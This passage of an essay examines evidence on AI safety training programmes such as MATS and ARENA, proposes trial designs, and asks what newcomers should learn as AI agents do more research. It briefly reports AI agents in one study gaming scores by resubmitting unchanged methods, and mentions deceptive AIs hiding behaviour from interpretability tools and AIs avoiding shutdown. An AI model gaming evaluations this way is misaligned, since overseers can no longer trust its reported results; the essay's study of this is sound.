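The last row assumes that 70 of the 100 people who narrowly missed a place were determined. Comparing graduates with those 100 people removes most, but not all, of the false effect.

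Real courses probably do teach people something. The example shows only that their published figures would look much the same if they didn't. Better selection also makes those figures look more impressive. MATS accepted about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its tenth cohort, and ARENA took 27 people from 571 applications for its latest course, so both can easily select people who would have done well anyway.

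Even if a graduate would never have got a job without a programme, the employer might have hired somebody equally good instead. In that case the programme has changed who does the work without increasing how much gets done. Thomas-Walters found no programme with published evidence on this. Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, while the field is short of senior mentors and managers. If so, many junior jobs would have had another good applicant.

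### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, ARENA and MATS, and found that none had published results with a comparison group. BlueDot's experiment with feedback is a partial exception, but it compared two versions of one course component, not people who took the course with people who didn't. Only two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

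Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes estimate their effect with a regression discontinuity design, using the scores they already give applicants. Researchers plot an outcome, such as working in AI safety 18 months later, against the application score and look for a sudden jump at the admission cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump there is probably due to the programme. Nobody has to lose a place for the study, and much of the information about careers is public. But a single cohort has too few people near the cutoff, so several programmes would need to pool their data and get applicants' consent or another legal basis for using it.

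The design depends on selection being fairly noisy near the cutoff, and some evidence suggests that it is. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Mentors rated only people who had been admitted, most of whom could already code well, so coding ability may still matter. The ratings are also crude. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation.

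Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, another bootcamp, objected that a comparison at the cutoff misses the people who matter most. In their experience, the best three participants out of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together, and those three are well above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. A funder could learn from a jump in outcomes at the cutoff whether to pay for ten more places, but would learn little about whether the programme was worth running.

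Even a well-designed comparison of job outcomes can't establish whether people learned anything, which requires looking at their research. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a member of ARENA's staff mentioned an unpublished analysis of borderline applicants. Attending ARENA affected what they went on to do, but the staff member acknowledged that the effect could come from having ARENA on a CV.

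### Bootcamps for biologists

In a 2017 paper, *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students in life sciences*, David Feldon and colleagues followed 294 students at 53 American institutions, some of whom had attended a bootcamp or summer programme lasting up to several weeks. They found no statistically significant difference between attendees and non-attendees on any of 115 measures of research skill, integration into the academic community and scholarly output. Earlier studies had called such programmes effective because participants liked them and thought them valuable, and alignment bootcamps mostly rely on the same kind of evidence.

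The students were not randomly assigned to bootcamps, so a real benefit could have been hidden if less prepared students were more likely to attend. All of them were doing a PhD, and those who skipped the bootcamp may have learned the same things in the laboratory a few months later. Many people who attend ARENA have no laboratory to learn in. The result is therefore a better reason to doubt the value of a bootcamp for someone about to start a supervised fellowship than for a software engineer studying alone.

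In 2019, Feldon and other colleagues used data on 336 PhD students to study who in a laboratory helps students improve. Junior students were more than four times as likely to show improving research skills when postdocs and senior students took an active part in laboratory discussions. The professor's mentoring did not significantly predict improvement. This study was observational too, and good laboratories may attract both active postdocs and students who learn fast. But if the same is true in alignment, a fellow may learn more from sharing an office with people a year or two ahead than from a weekly meeting with a well-known mentor. Fellowships could easily test this by randomly assigning some fellows to sit with experienced researchers.

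### A trial of two curricula

The dispute about ARENA's curriculum would be a good subject for a trial. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a research manager at MATS who had taken the course and taught on it, argued that the exercises leave out most of what makes research hard. They are small and well defined, and each comes with tests that tell people whether their answer is right. The proposal was for participants to learn the course material beforehand and, after an optional week on tools and working habits, spend four weeks on four short research projects. ARENA's staff member expected this to work better for people who already knew the material, but doubted that many would get through it on their own. Others in the discussion thought people would get lost in one-week projects without a lot of help.

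To compare the exercises with the projects, organisers could admit people in the usual way, provided they would accept either version. They would then give everyone a short research task, pair people with similar scores and experience, and toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the exercises and who gets the projects. This avoids the main ethical objection to randomising, that a strong applicant might lose a place by chance. Both versions should have the same length, number of teachers, building and careers advice.

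Six months later, everyone would take a paid two-part test. They would first spend a week investigating an open question about a small model, on a topic that neither version had covered, and then look for errors that the organisers had planted in somebody else's experiment. The second part matters because the investigation resembles the projects and might favour people who had practised them. Three researchers who didn't know which version a person had taken would score the results. They would judge whether the experiments could distinguish between the likely explanations and whether the conclusion followed, and someone would rerun the code. Scorers should agree more often on these questions than on which of two proposals is more promising, where experienced researchers agree little more often than chance. The organisers should publish the scoring rules and the planned analysis before the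 course starts, and record jobs and papers separately.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

15.7/*d*²

people. Adjusting for scores on the first task would reduce this by a quarter if those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the final ones. But people who learn together also influence one another. With classes of 13, and 5% of the variation in scores due to which class someone was in, the trial needs 1.6 times as many people. It also needs extra people to allow for perhaps 15% dropping out.

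| Difference to detect | People per group, by the formula | Total after the adjustments | Time at 75 people a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 standard deviations | 32 | 92 | 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 63 | 178 | 2.4 years |
| 0.3 | 175 | 492 | 6.6 years |

ARENA trains about 75 people a year, so it would need about two and a half years to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If two other bootcamps of the same size joined in, this could fall to about ten months. In-person courses can't realistically detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but a large online course could do so by randomising whole discussion groups. By the same formula, BlueDot's experiment with 81 proposals could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from one round of comments.

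If the trial with 178 people found no difference, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.35 standard deviations in either direction. That would rule out a large advantage for either version, and organisers could then reasonably choose the cheaper one. A trial would need many more people to show whether the projects suit those with research experience and the exercises suit those without it. That may well be true, since much of the argument in the comments was about how experienced ARENA's participants already are.

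## What should newcomers learn when AI does much of the research?

A trial of ARENA's curriculum would take about two and a half years, and the work it prepares participants for may look quite different by then. MATS asked employers in early 2024 and again in late 2025 what they want from new researchers. Employers' preferences barely changed, but their expectations shifted because AI agents had begun to do much of the programming.

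### What employers told MATS

For the first round, MATS interviewed 31 people for half an hour to two hours each, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors start new lines of research, usually from a theory of what advanced AI will be like. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but are best at managing people and communicating the work.

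Most organisations wanted Iterators, but those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Safety teams at the large AI companies needed people to run a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations mostly existed because one Connector had an idea, and they wanted staff to test that idea rather than propose others. One interviewee, when MATS asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, said there were plenty of such people and many of their ideas weren't very good. MATS decided to favour Iterators in its admissions, partly because they are easier to identify and train. Connectors develop through years of reading and arguing with experienced researchers, and have little to show for most of that time.

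MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. MATS called research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate", but said bootcamp-style technical training remains important. It said in the comments that AI companies still want Iterators but increasingly look for ones with exceptional taste, because they think AI will largely replace the other skills in a few years.

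These are summaries of impressions from conversations, not survey results. MATS chose the organisations. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, so readers can't check who said what, and the two rounds may also have drawn on different people. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. When a reader asked how well that year's report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

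Employers may also be the wrong people to ask. One commenter compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built around one agenda has little reason to hire someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken, even if the field badly needs that person. MATS similarly says that new agenda-setters may be worth more to the field than additional staff for existing agendas.

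Hiring records are better evidence about jobs than interviews are. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that a shrinking share of the company's technical hires were junior, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of junior technical employees would have roughly doubled. These figures also cover all technical work at one company, most of which isn't alignment.

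### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a way to track how much of a lab's research AI does. The September 2026 paper estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means, roughly, doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

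According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The 26% is therefore a company's estimate of its own work, based on its own models' ratings. It also covers AI research and development as a whole, not alignment research specifically. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reported that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, although the company counted work that served both safety and capabilities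 as capabilities.

Outside researchers have also found a large effect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

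Faster programming changes how researchers spend their time. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) pointed out in a note for METR that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but estimated that it at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. For a simple illustration, suppose a researcher spends 60% of a project on code, and agents make that part eight times faster. The project now takes

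0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475

of the time it used to, and coding has fallen from 60% of the researcher's work to 16%. The researcher spends the other 84% on things like choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding what the result means. A course that still spends most of its hours on coding would seem to be preparing people for a small part of the job.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

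AI agents have also done alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. It could then read what the other agents had found and try again. Each failure had between three and five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

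(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

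Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to come up with a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

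The comparison was not fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With about four human ideas per failure, an agent's method would win about 97% of the time even if every idea had the same chance of being the best. The study shows that many cheap attempts beat a few careful ones on this sort of task, but it provides little evidence about who has better ideas. Agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the number of attempts may be all that matters to a company that wants the failure fixed.

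In another test, more relevant to teaching, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas, which the agents could later abandon, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores. An experienced researcher's sense of where to begin, a large part of what people mean by research taste, made no measurable difference.

The tasks were easy to automate because people had already chosen the failures, defined each one as a specific behaviour, and built benchmarks that a computer could score. Each attempt also took only half an hour, so the agents could make many bad ones. Chen and colleagues contrast these tasks with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which have no score to raise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that on such tasks, AI researchers could produce compelling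 work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a system when they hadn't.

Quick feedback helps students as well as AI agents, so newcomers learn fastest on the kind of work that AI is taking over first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems given a published paper's code and data could reproduce its results about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, they had saturated the benchmark for this task. Repeating a published experiment is the standard first project in interpretability, and a student can now have AI do much of it.

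### Should courses drop execution and teach judgement?

The case for no longer teaching newcomers to write code and run experiments is fairly strong. Employers expect to need fewer people to run experiments, and they already value judgement more when they hire. AI agents still struggle with judgement. Most models that took the TASTE test did no better than chance at picking the stronger of two safety proposals. Experts reviewed two papers that AI agents had produced in 2026 and rejected both. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at abandoning dead ends. On this view, newcomers should spend their limited time on choosing problems, designing measurements and criticising results, and let agents write the code.

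People seem to learn to judge experiments by running them. The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when generated code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. The senior engineers presumably acquired much of this judgement by writing and debugging code themselves. They may also know their company's systems better, or have stayed in the job because they were good at it, so the comparison doesn't prove that practice made the difference. But it counts against the idea that beginners can go straight to supervising agents.

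*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, points to the same gap. About 37% described using AI for work they previously couldn't do. The researchers concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers. Developers are poorly placed to judge work that they couldn't do themselves until recently.

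This judgement helps a researcher catch cheating by AI agents, which Chen and colleagues confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical runs will be about 3 points above the method's true average, which could easily pass for an improvement. A student who has trained the same model several times and seen its scores vary will ask how many runs there were, which a student who has only read agents' reports may not think to do.

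Supervising agents would also teach this slowly, because obvious faults are rare. At a rate of 39 in 1,601, a student who carefully checked 20 attempts would have only a 39% chance of seeing any cheating. The attempts would also contain honest mistakes, but a beginner who writes their own experiments makes several a day and has to track each one down. Teachers could plant faults in agents' work to give students more practice, but the students would then learn to find only the kinds of fault their teachers had thought of.

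So AI doing a task well is not enough reason to stop teaching it. Courses used to teach execution because employers paid for it and because it trained judgement, and only the first reason has clearly weakened. To train judgement, courses can probably teach somewhat less execution than before. A newcomer probably needs to write a transformer, train a probe and debug a training run by hand a few times, until they can tell when a result looks wrong. They don't need to become fast at it, though speed was a large part of what made someone a good Iterator.

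Agents could also help students learn judgement faster. A student who used them to run ten short experiments a week instead of two could check about 500 predictions a year instead of 100. This works only if the student writes down each prediction first and reads the results closely, and time to read can quickly become the limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

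### What happens when people learn with AI

The trial closest to a bootcamp exercise is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published by Anthropic. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task using an unfamiliar Python library and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for checking an agent's code. Engineers with the assistant finished the task about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

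Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or fix the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. Participants chose how to use it, though, so the better scores may have come from people who were more curious or knew more to begin with. The study also used a single short task, and engineers who used the library for a month might have caught up.

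Trials of AI tutors have had opposite results, so a course can't assume that providing one will help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), some high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. On a later exam without AI, those who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors in that trial designed the AI tools for their own classes, and students mostly took supervised exams on paper. The two trials involved students of different ages, so comparing them can't show that the instructors' designs made the difference. But in the high-school trial, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers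 largely avoided the harm, so a tutor's design does seem to matter.

An AI tutor can teach material that has known answers. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems themselves. Such a tutor could be very useful to a newcomer learning linear algebra alone.

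It isn't clear that students should struggle before they ask for help. In an experiment with 334 university students, some could use an AI tutor throughout a 25-minute session on economics, while others had to study alone first. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that access to AI raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and that students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. These students asked for help when they got stuck and built up their understanding step by step. The result seems to conflict with research on productive failure, but the students who had to wait were studying a textbook, not attempting a problem, and 25 minutes is too short to show whether students come to depend on the tutor.

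*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed people for much longer. It linked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces a ban on AI, to the entry lists of two international contests that prohibit it. The records from 2018 to 2025 are consistent with the idea that people who use AI alongside their own practice get into the contests, while people who use it to replace practice don't. Nobody assigned these programmers to one habit or the other, so the data can't show that the habit caused the difference. But the study identifies a problem for any course with online exercises. Two people can submit the same AI-assisted answer when only one of them could have written it without AI, so the teacher can't tell from the answers who has learned something.

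Nanda advises newcomers to use language models heavily while they learn, for instance by asking a model to criticise their own summary of a paper. The trials mostly support this kind of use, in which the student thinks first or asks for an explanation. They give much less support to having a model complete the exercises. Students may find it harder to avoid handing over the work in a research project, because Nanda's students are also trying to finish something within a week or two and an agent can write the code in minutes. A student could let the agent write only the kinds of code they have already written by hand.

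All of these trials measured knowledge or skills that a test can score. None followed people long enough to see whether learning with AI made them better or worse at choosing a research problem or noticing a misleading result, the abilities employers say they will want most. A bootcamp could get some early evidence by having participants spend an hour each week working without AI to explain a surprising result from their own project. If they get better at using agents but no better at explaining such results, participants are probably leaving too much of the work to the agents.

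## Why do experienced researchers disagree about what to teach first?

Advisers who agree that beginners should still run some experiments by hand can give the same beginner opposite advice. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo tells people with little research experience to find the best mentor they can, work with neural networks regularly, and not plan on doing mainly conceptual research until they are senior. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt advises starting by breaking whole proposals for safe AI and reading very little. The two disagree about AI, but they are also writing for different readers.

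### Which student, and which job?

tsvibt begins by sending away anyone who mainly wants a job, and doesn't especially recommend the work to anyone else either. In tsvibt's view, it is so hard that stopping research on AI capabilities matters more. A reader who wants to join a safety team could therefore follow Ngo's advice without rejecting anything tsvibt believes.

Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) makes these differences explicit by separating people who lead research from people who carry out other people's projects, and theoretical work from empirical work. Strong software engineers could apply to some safety teams immediately, because Anthropic said it could teach them the machine learning. People who wanted to lead empirical research would usually do a PhD first. Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation with junior jobs in theory, so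 a mathematician who wanted to do theory had to be ready to lead. An adviser can clear up this part of the disagreement by asking what job the student wants.

Advisers may also care about different outcomes. Rogers-Smith told students to choose a first research topic that interested their supervisor, because they would get more feedback, and not to worry about whether it helped with alignment. This is good career advice, but someone who funds alignment research would get none while the student worked on another topic. The field also benefits when people spread out over several agendas, even if each person could find a job more easily in a popular one. Researchers could estimate how often these aims conflict by following students who began outside alignment and counting how many later worked on it, but the results wouldn't determine how much job security a student should give up.

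Researchers also disagree because programmes differ in what they can supervise. Ngo wrote that alignment lacked mentorship more than anything else, and MATS favours Iterators partly because they are easier to train. Reading courses and bootcamps may choose their topics in the same way, though this is only an inference. A programme with five interpretability mentors and no theorists will sensibly teach interpretability. Applicants can find out whether a lack of mentors limits what a programme teaches by asking the organisers what they would add if they could hire one more.

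### The adviser's own path

Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things for a year, and got a first grant for alignment research in late 2019, without having gone to graduate school. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth recommends a similar path to people who want to set their own agenda. Wentworth advises newcomers to use whatever they know that others in the field don't, as Wentworth did with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. The topics in the *Study Guide* are likewise ones Wentworth found useful. But Wentworth says that nobody knows the right combination of background knowledge.

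Ngo's advice drew on personal experience too. Ngo suggested that people who have found work that suits them may eventually feel frustrated that everyone else is missing the point. Some top researchers who read a draft said they had never felt this. Ngo included their objection, but most advice doesn't include responses from people who succeeded in another way.

Advisers plausibly tend to recommend the path they took, but this is an inference from a few guides. There is also a selection effect, because people who tried a path and left the field rarely write guides to it. Suppose 100 people study alone and 10 of them become researchers, while 20 people join a laboratory and 6 of them do. More advisers will have studied alone, even though joining a laboratory worked three times as often. Better records could largely settle which path works better, provided they included everyone who started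 and accounted for how well prepared they were.

### What do surveys show about difficulty and time?

Some advisers explain how their beliefs about alignment affect their advice. tsvibt assumes that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution, and concludes that newcomers can't learn the important problems by reading about them. Wentworth argues that a field without the right concepts needs people who aren't committed to existing strategies. Ngo thought that students should choose a supervisor who would be excited about alignment-relevant work, because PhDs were long and the time before powerful AI was short.

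These beliefs alone don't determine the advice. Wentworth and tsvibt both think the problem is very hard, but Wentworth puts much more weight on technical study. Ngo thought even partial success in alignment theory could matter a great deal, but steered most beginners towards experiments, partly because theory seemed to require exceptional mathematical skill.

Surveys show that such beliefs vary widely. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's questionnaire, nearly all of them recruited through a LessWrong post. Respondents generally disagreed, on a five-point agreement scale, that "alignment research is on track to solve alignment". Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things as well as people, within five years. They were most excited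 about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory.

Respondents also had to predict their colleagues' answers. They did this well for research directions, but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. A newcomer who asked them what the field believed about timelines would have got the wrong answer. Only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so the survey is weaker evidence about experienced researchers than its size suggests.

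O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and again on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by the product of the two average scores, and six of the top ten were about evaluating dangerous capabilities.

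This method puts slow work at a disadvantage. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while an area that scores 3.5 for both gets 12.25. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on, was one of eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable on this budget. Wentworth could accept that result without changing any advice. Very few people rated each area, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from only three.

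A broader survey shows that beliefs about AI go together with professional background. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers tended to disagree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine that Field reports are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same fellowship. The survey can't show whether their work changed their beliefs or their beliefs led them to the work.

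People who work on safety don't all hold the standard views. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to ideas such as takeover by misaligned AI being the main threat. In 2026, CaML, a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate, asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. In an open poll, 84% said they will, but a panel of 14 researchers was split. Several panel members work on animal welfare, so they aren't typical alignment researchers. One reader also told CaML that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how they defined the terms.

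None of these surveys reports what respondents would teach a newcomer, so the evidence that beliefs shape advice comes from the few advisers who explain their reasons. A short survey could test this link by asking researchers how hard they think alignment is and how soon they expect advanced AI, then having them advise the same imaginary students. About 85 respondents would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a belief and the advice, and about 29 would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

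### Could evidence change the advisers' minds?

Suppose one adviser thinks today's methods have a 70% chance of working on far more capable systems, and another thinks the chance is 10%. They agree on a test that the methods would pass 90% of the time if they will work on those systems and 20% of the time if they won't. After one pass, their estimates are 91% and 33%, almost as far apart as before. After three passes on independent tests, the first adviser's estimate is above 99% and the second's is 91%. But the second adviser may think the methods are equally likely to pass whether or not they will work on those systems, because a model weaker than people can't show how a much stronger one will behave. Then the second adviser's estimate stays at 10% however many tests the methods pass.

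In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would move both sides of a similar dispute. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with very good records at general forecasting. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities, such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The study was about risk in general, not which alignment methods will work, but it gives little reason to expect that a few years of evidence will settle how hard alignment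 is.

Students can't yet use forecasting records to decide whom to believe about AI risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the first 38 results from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The results are a little more useful on timelines, because both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which domain experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. This is some reason to be careful with advice that depends on slow progress. Students will have to choose a degree before the question of timelines is settled.

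### Three newcomers, three sets of assumptions

Suppose three people ask what to do in the next six months: a software engineer with six years of experience who has never trained a neural network, a mathematician who has just finished a PhD and can program a little, and a second-year computer science student with a free summer. The answers in the table are inferred from the guides. The first column follows Wentworth and tsvibt most closely, the second Ngo, and the third Rogers-Smith.

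| Newcomer | Alignment needs new theory, and about 15 years remain | Current methods can be extended, and about five years remain | Both are uncertain, and the student wants a lasting career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineer | Keep the job, study some mathematics, and break alignment proposals with an experienced critic | Apply to safety teams now, and reproduce a paper while waiting | Apply now, and publish the code for a reproduced paper |
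| Mathematics PhD | Try one problem in agent foundations, and show somebody the results every two weeks | Start coding at once, and join a project on interpretability or oversight | Take the best supervised research place available, even if the topic is not alignment |
| Undergraduate | Take courses in several technical subjects, and try a small problem about agency in the summer | Learn to train models this term, and do experiments with a mentor in the summer | Spend the summer in the laboratory of a professor who has time to help, on the professor's topic |

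The engineer gets nearly the same advice in the second and third columns. Applying takes little effort, and a rejection may show the engineer what is missing. The advice dates from 2022, though, and employers now expect to need fewer people who mainly write code. Under any of the assumptions, the undergraduate should learn linear algebra, probability and programming, and then do a summer project. The columns differ mainly on the project's topic.

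The assumptions matter most for the mathematician, who already has the training the first adviser wants newcomers to get. Ngo thought mathematicians and physicists overestimate how much theory they need for deep learning, since first-year university mathematics is enough to start. The first adviser wouldn't tell the mathematician to spend years studying first either. Wentworth tells people with a broad technical background to try the problem and see how it goes. All nine answers have the newcomer attempting some work within six months, rather than only reading about alignment.

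An adviser who thinks the problem needs new theory and that only five years remain might reasonably tell all three to work on slowing AI down instead, as tsvibt would prefer.

### Does debating foundations help newcomers?

The engineer can apply for jobs without deciding whether current methods will work on superintelligence. The mathematician has more reason to decide, because the answer would change what they work on next week.

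There is a good argument for having this debate early. tsvibt has seen people go years without questioning an assumption, until they had built a research career on it. Nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence in advance, so researchers have to examine some assumptions by argument. The argument against is that experienced people who disagree have usually settled whatever they could easily test, so their remaining disagreement tends to be a general difference in outlook, which conversation rarely changes.

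The Forecasting Research Institute's results support both arguments. During the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, specifically the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4. But by the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Newcomers may benefit more from this ability than from reaching agreement, because they will have to work with people on both sides.

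It also took a lot of time, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Newcomers have less entrenched views than these participants, so a debate might change their minds more easily, but the reason could be that one speaker was more confident or that their friends had changed sides. In the study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

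A course could try a shorter version. Each student would write the best case for the view they reject, and someone who holds it would point out what is missing. Students would then list what they would do differently in the next month if that view were right. The engineer may have nothing to list and can go back to applying for jobs. The mathematician might write that they would train a small transformer before trying to prove anything. They could then spend another hour with an adviser from each side before choosing.
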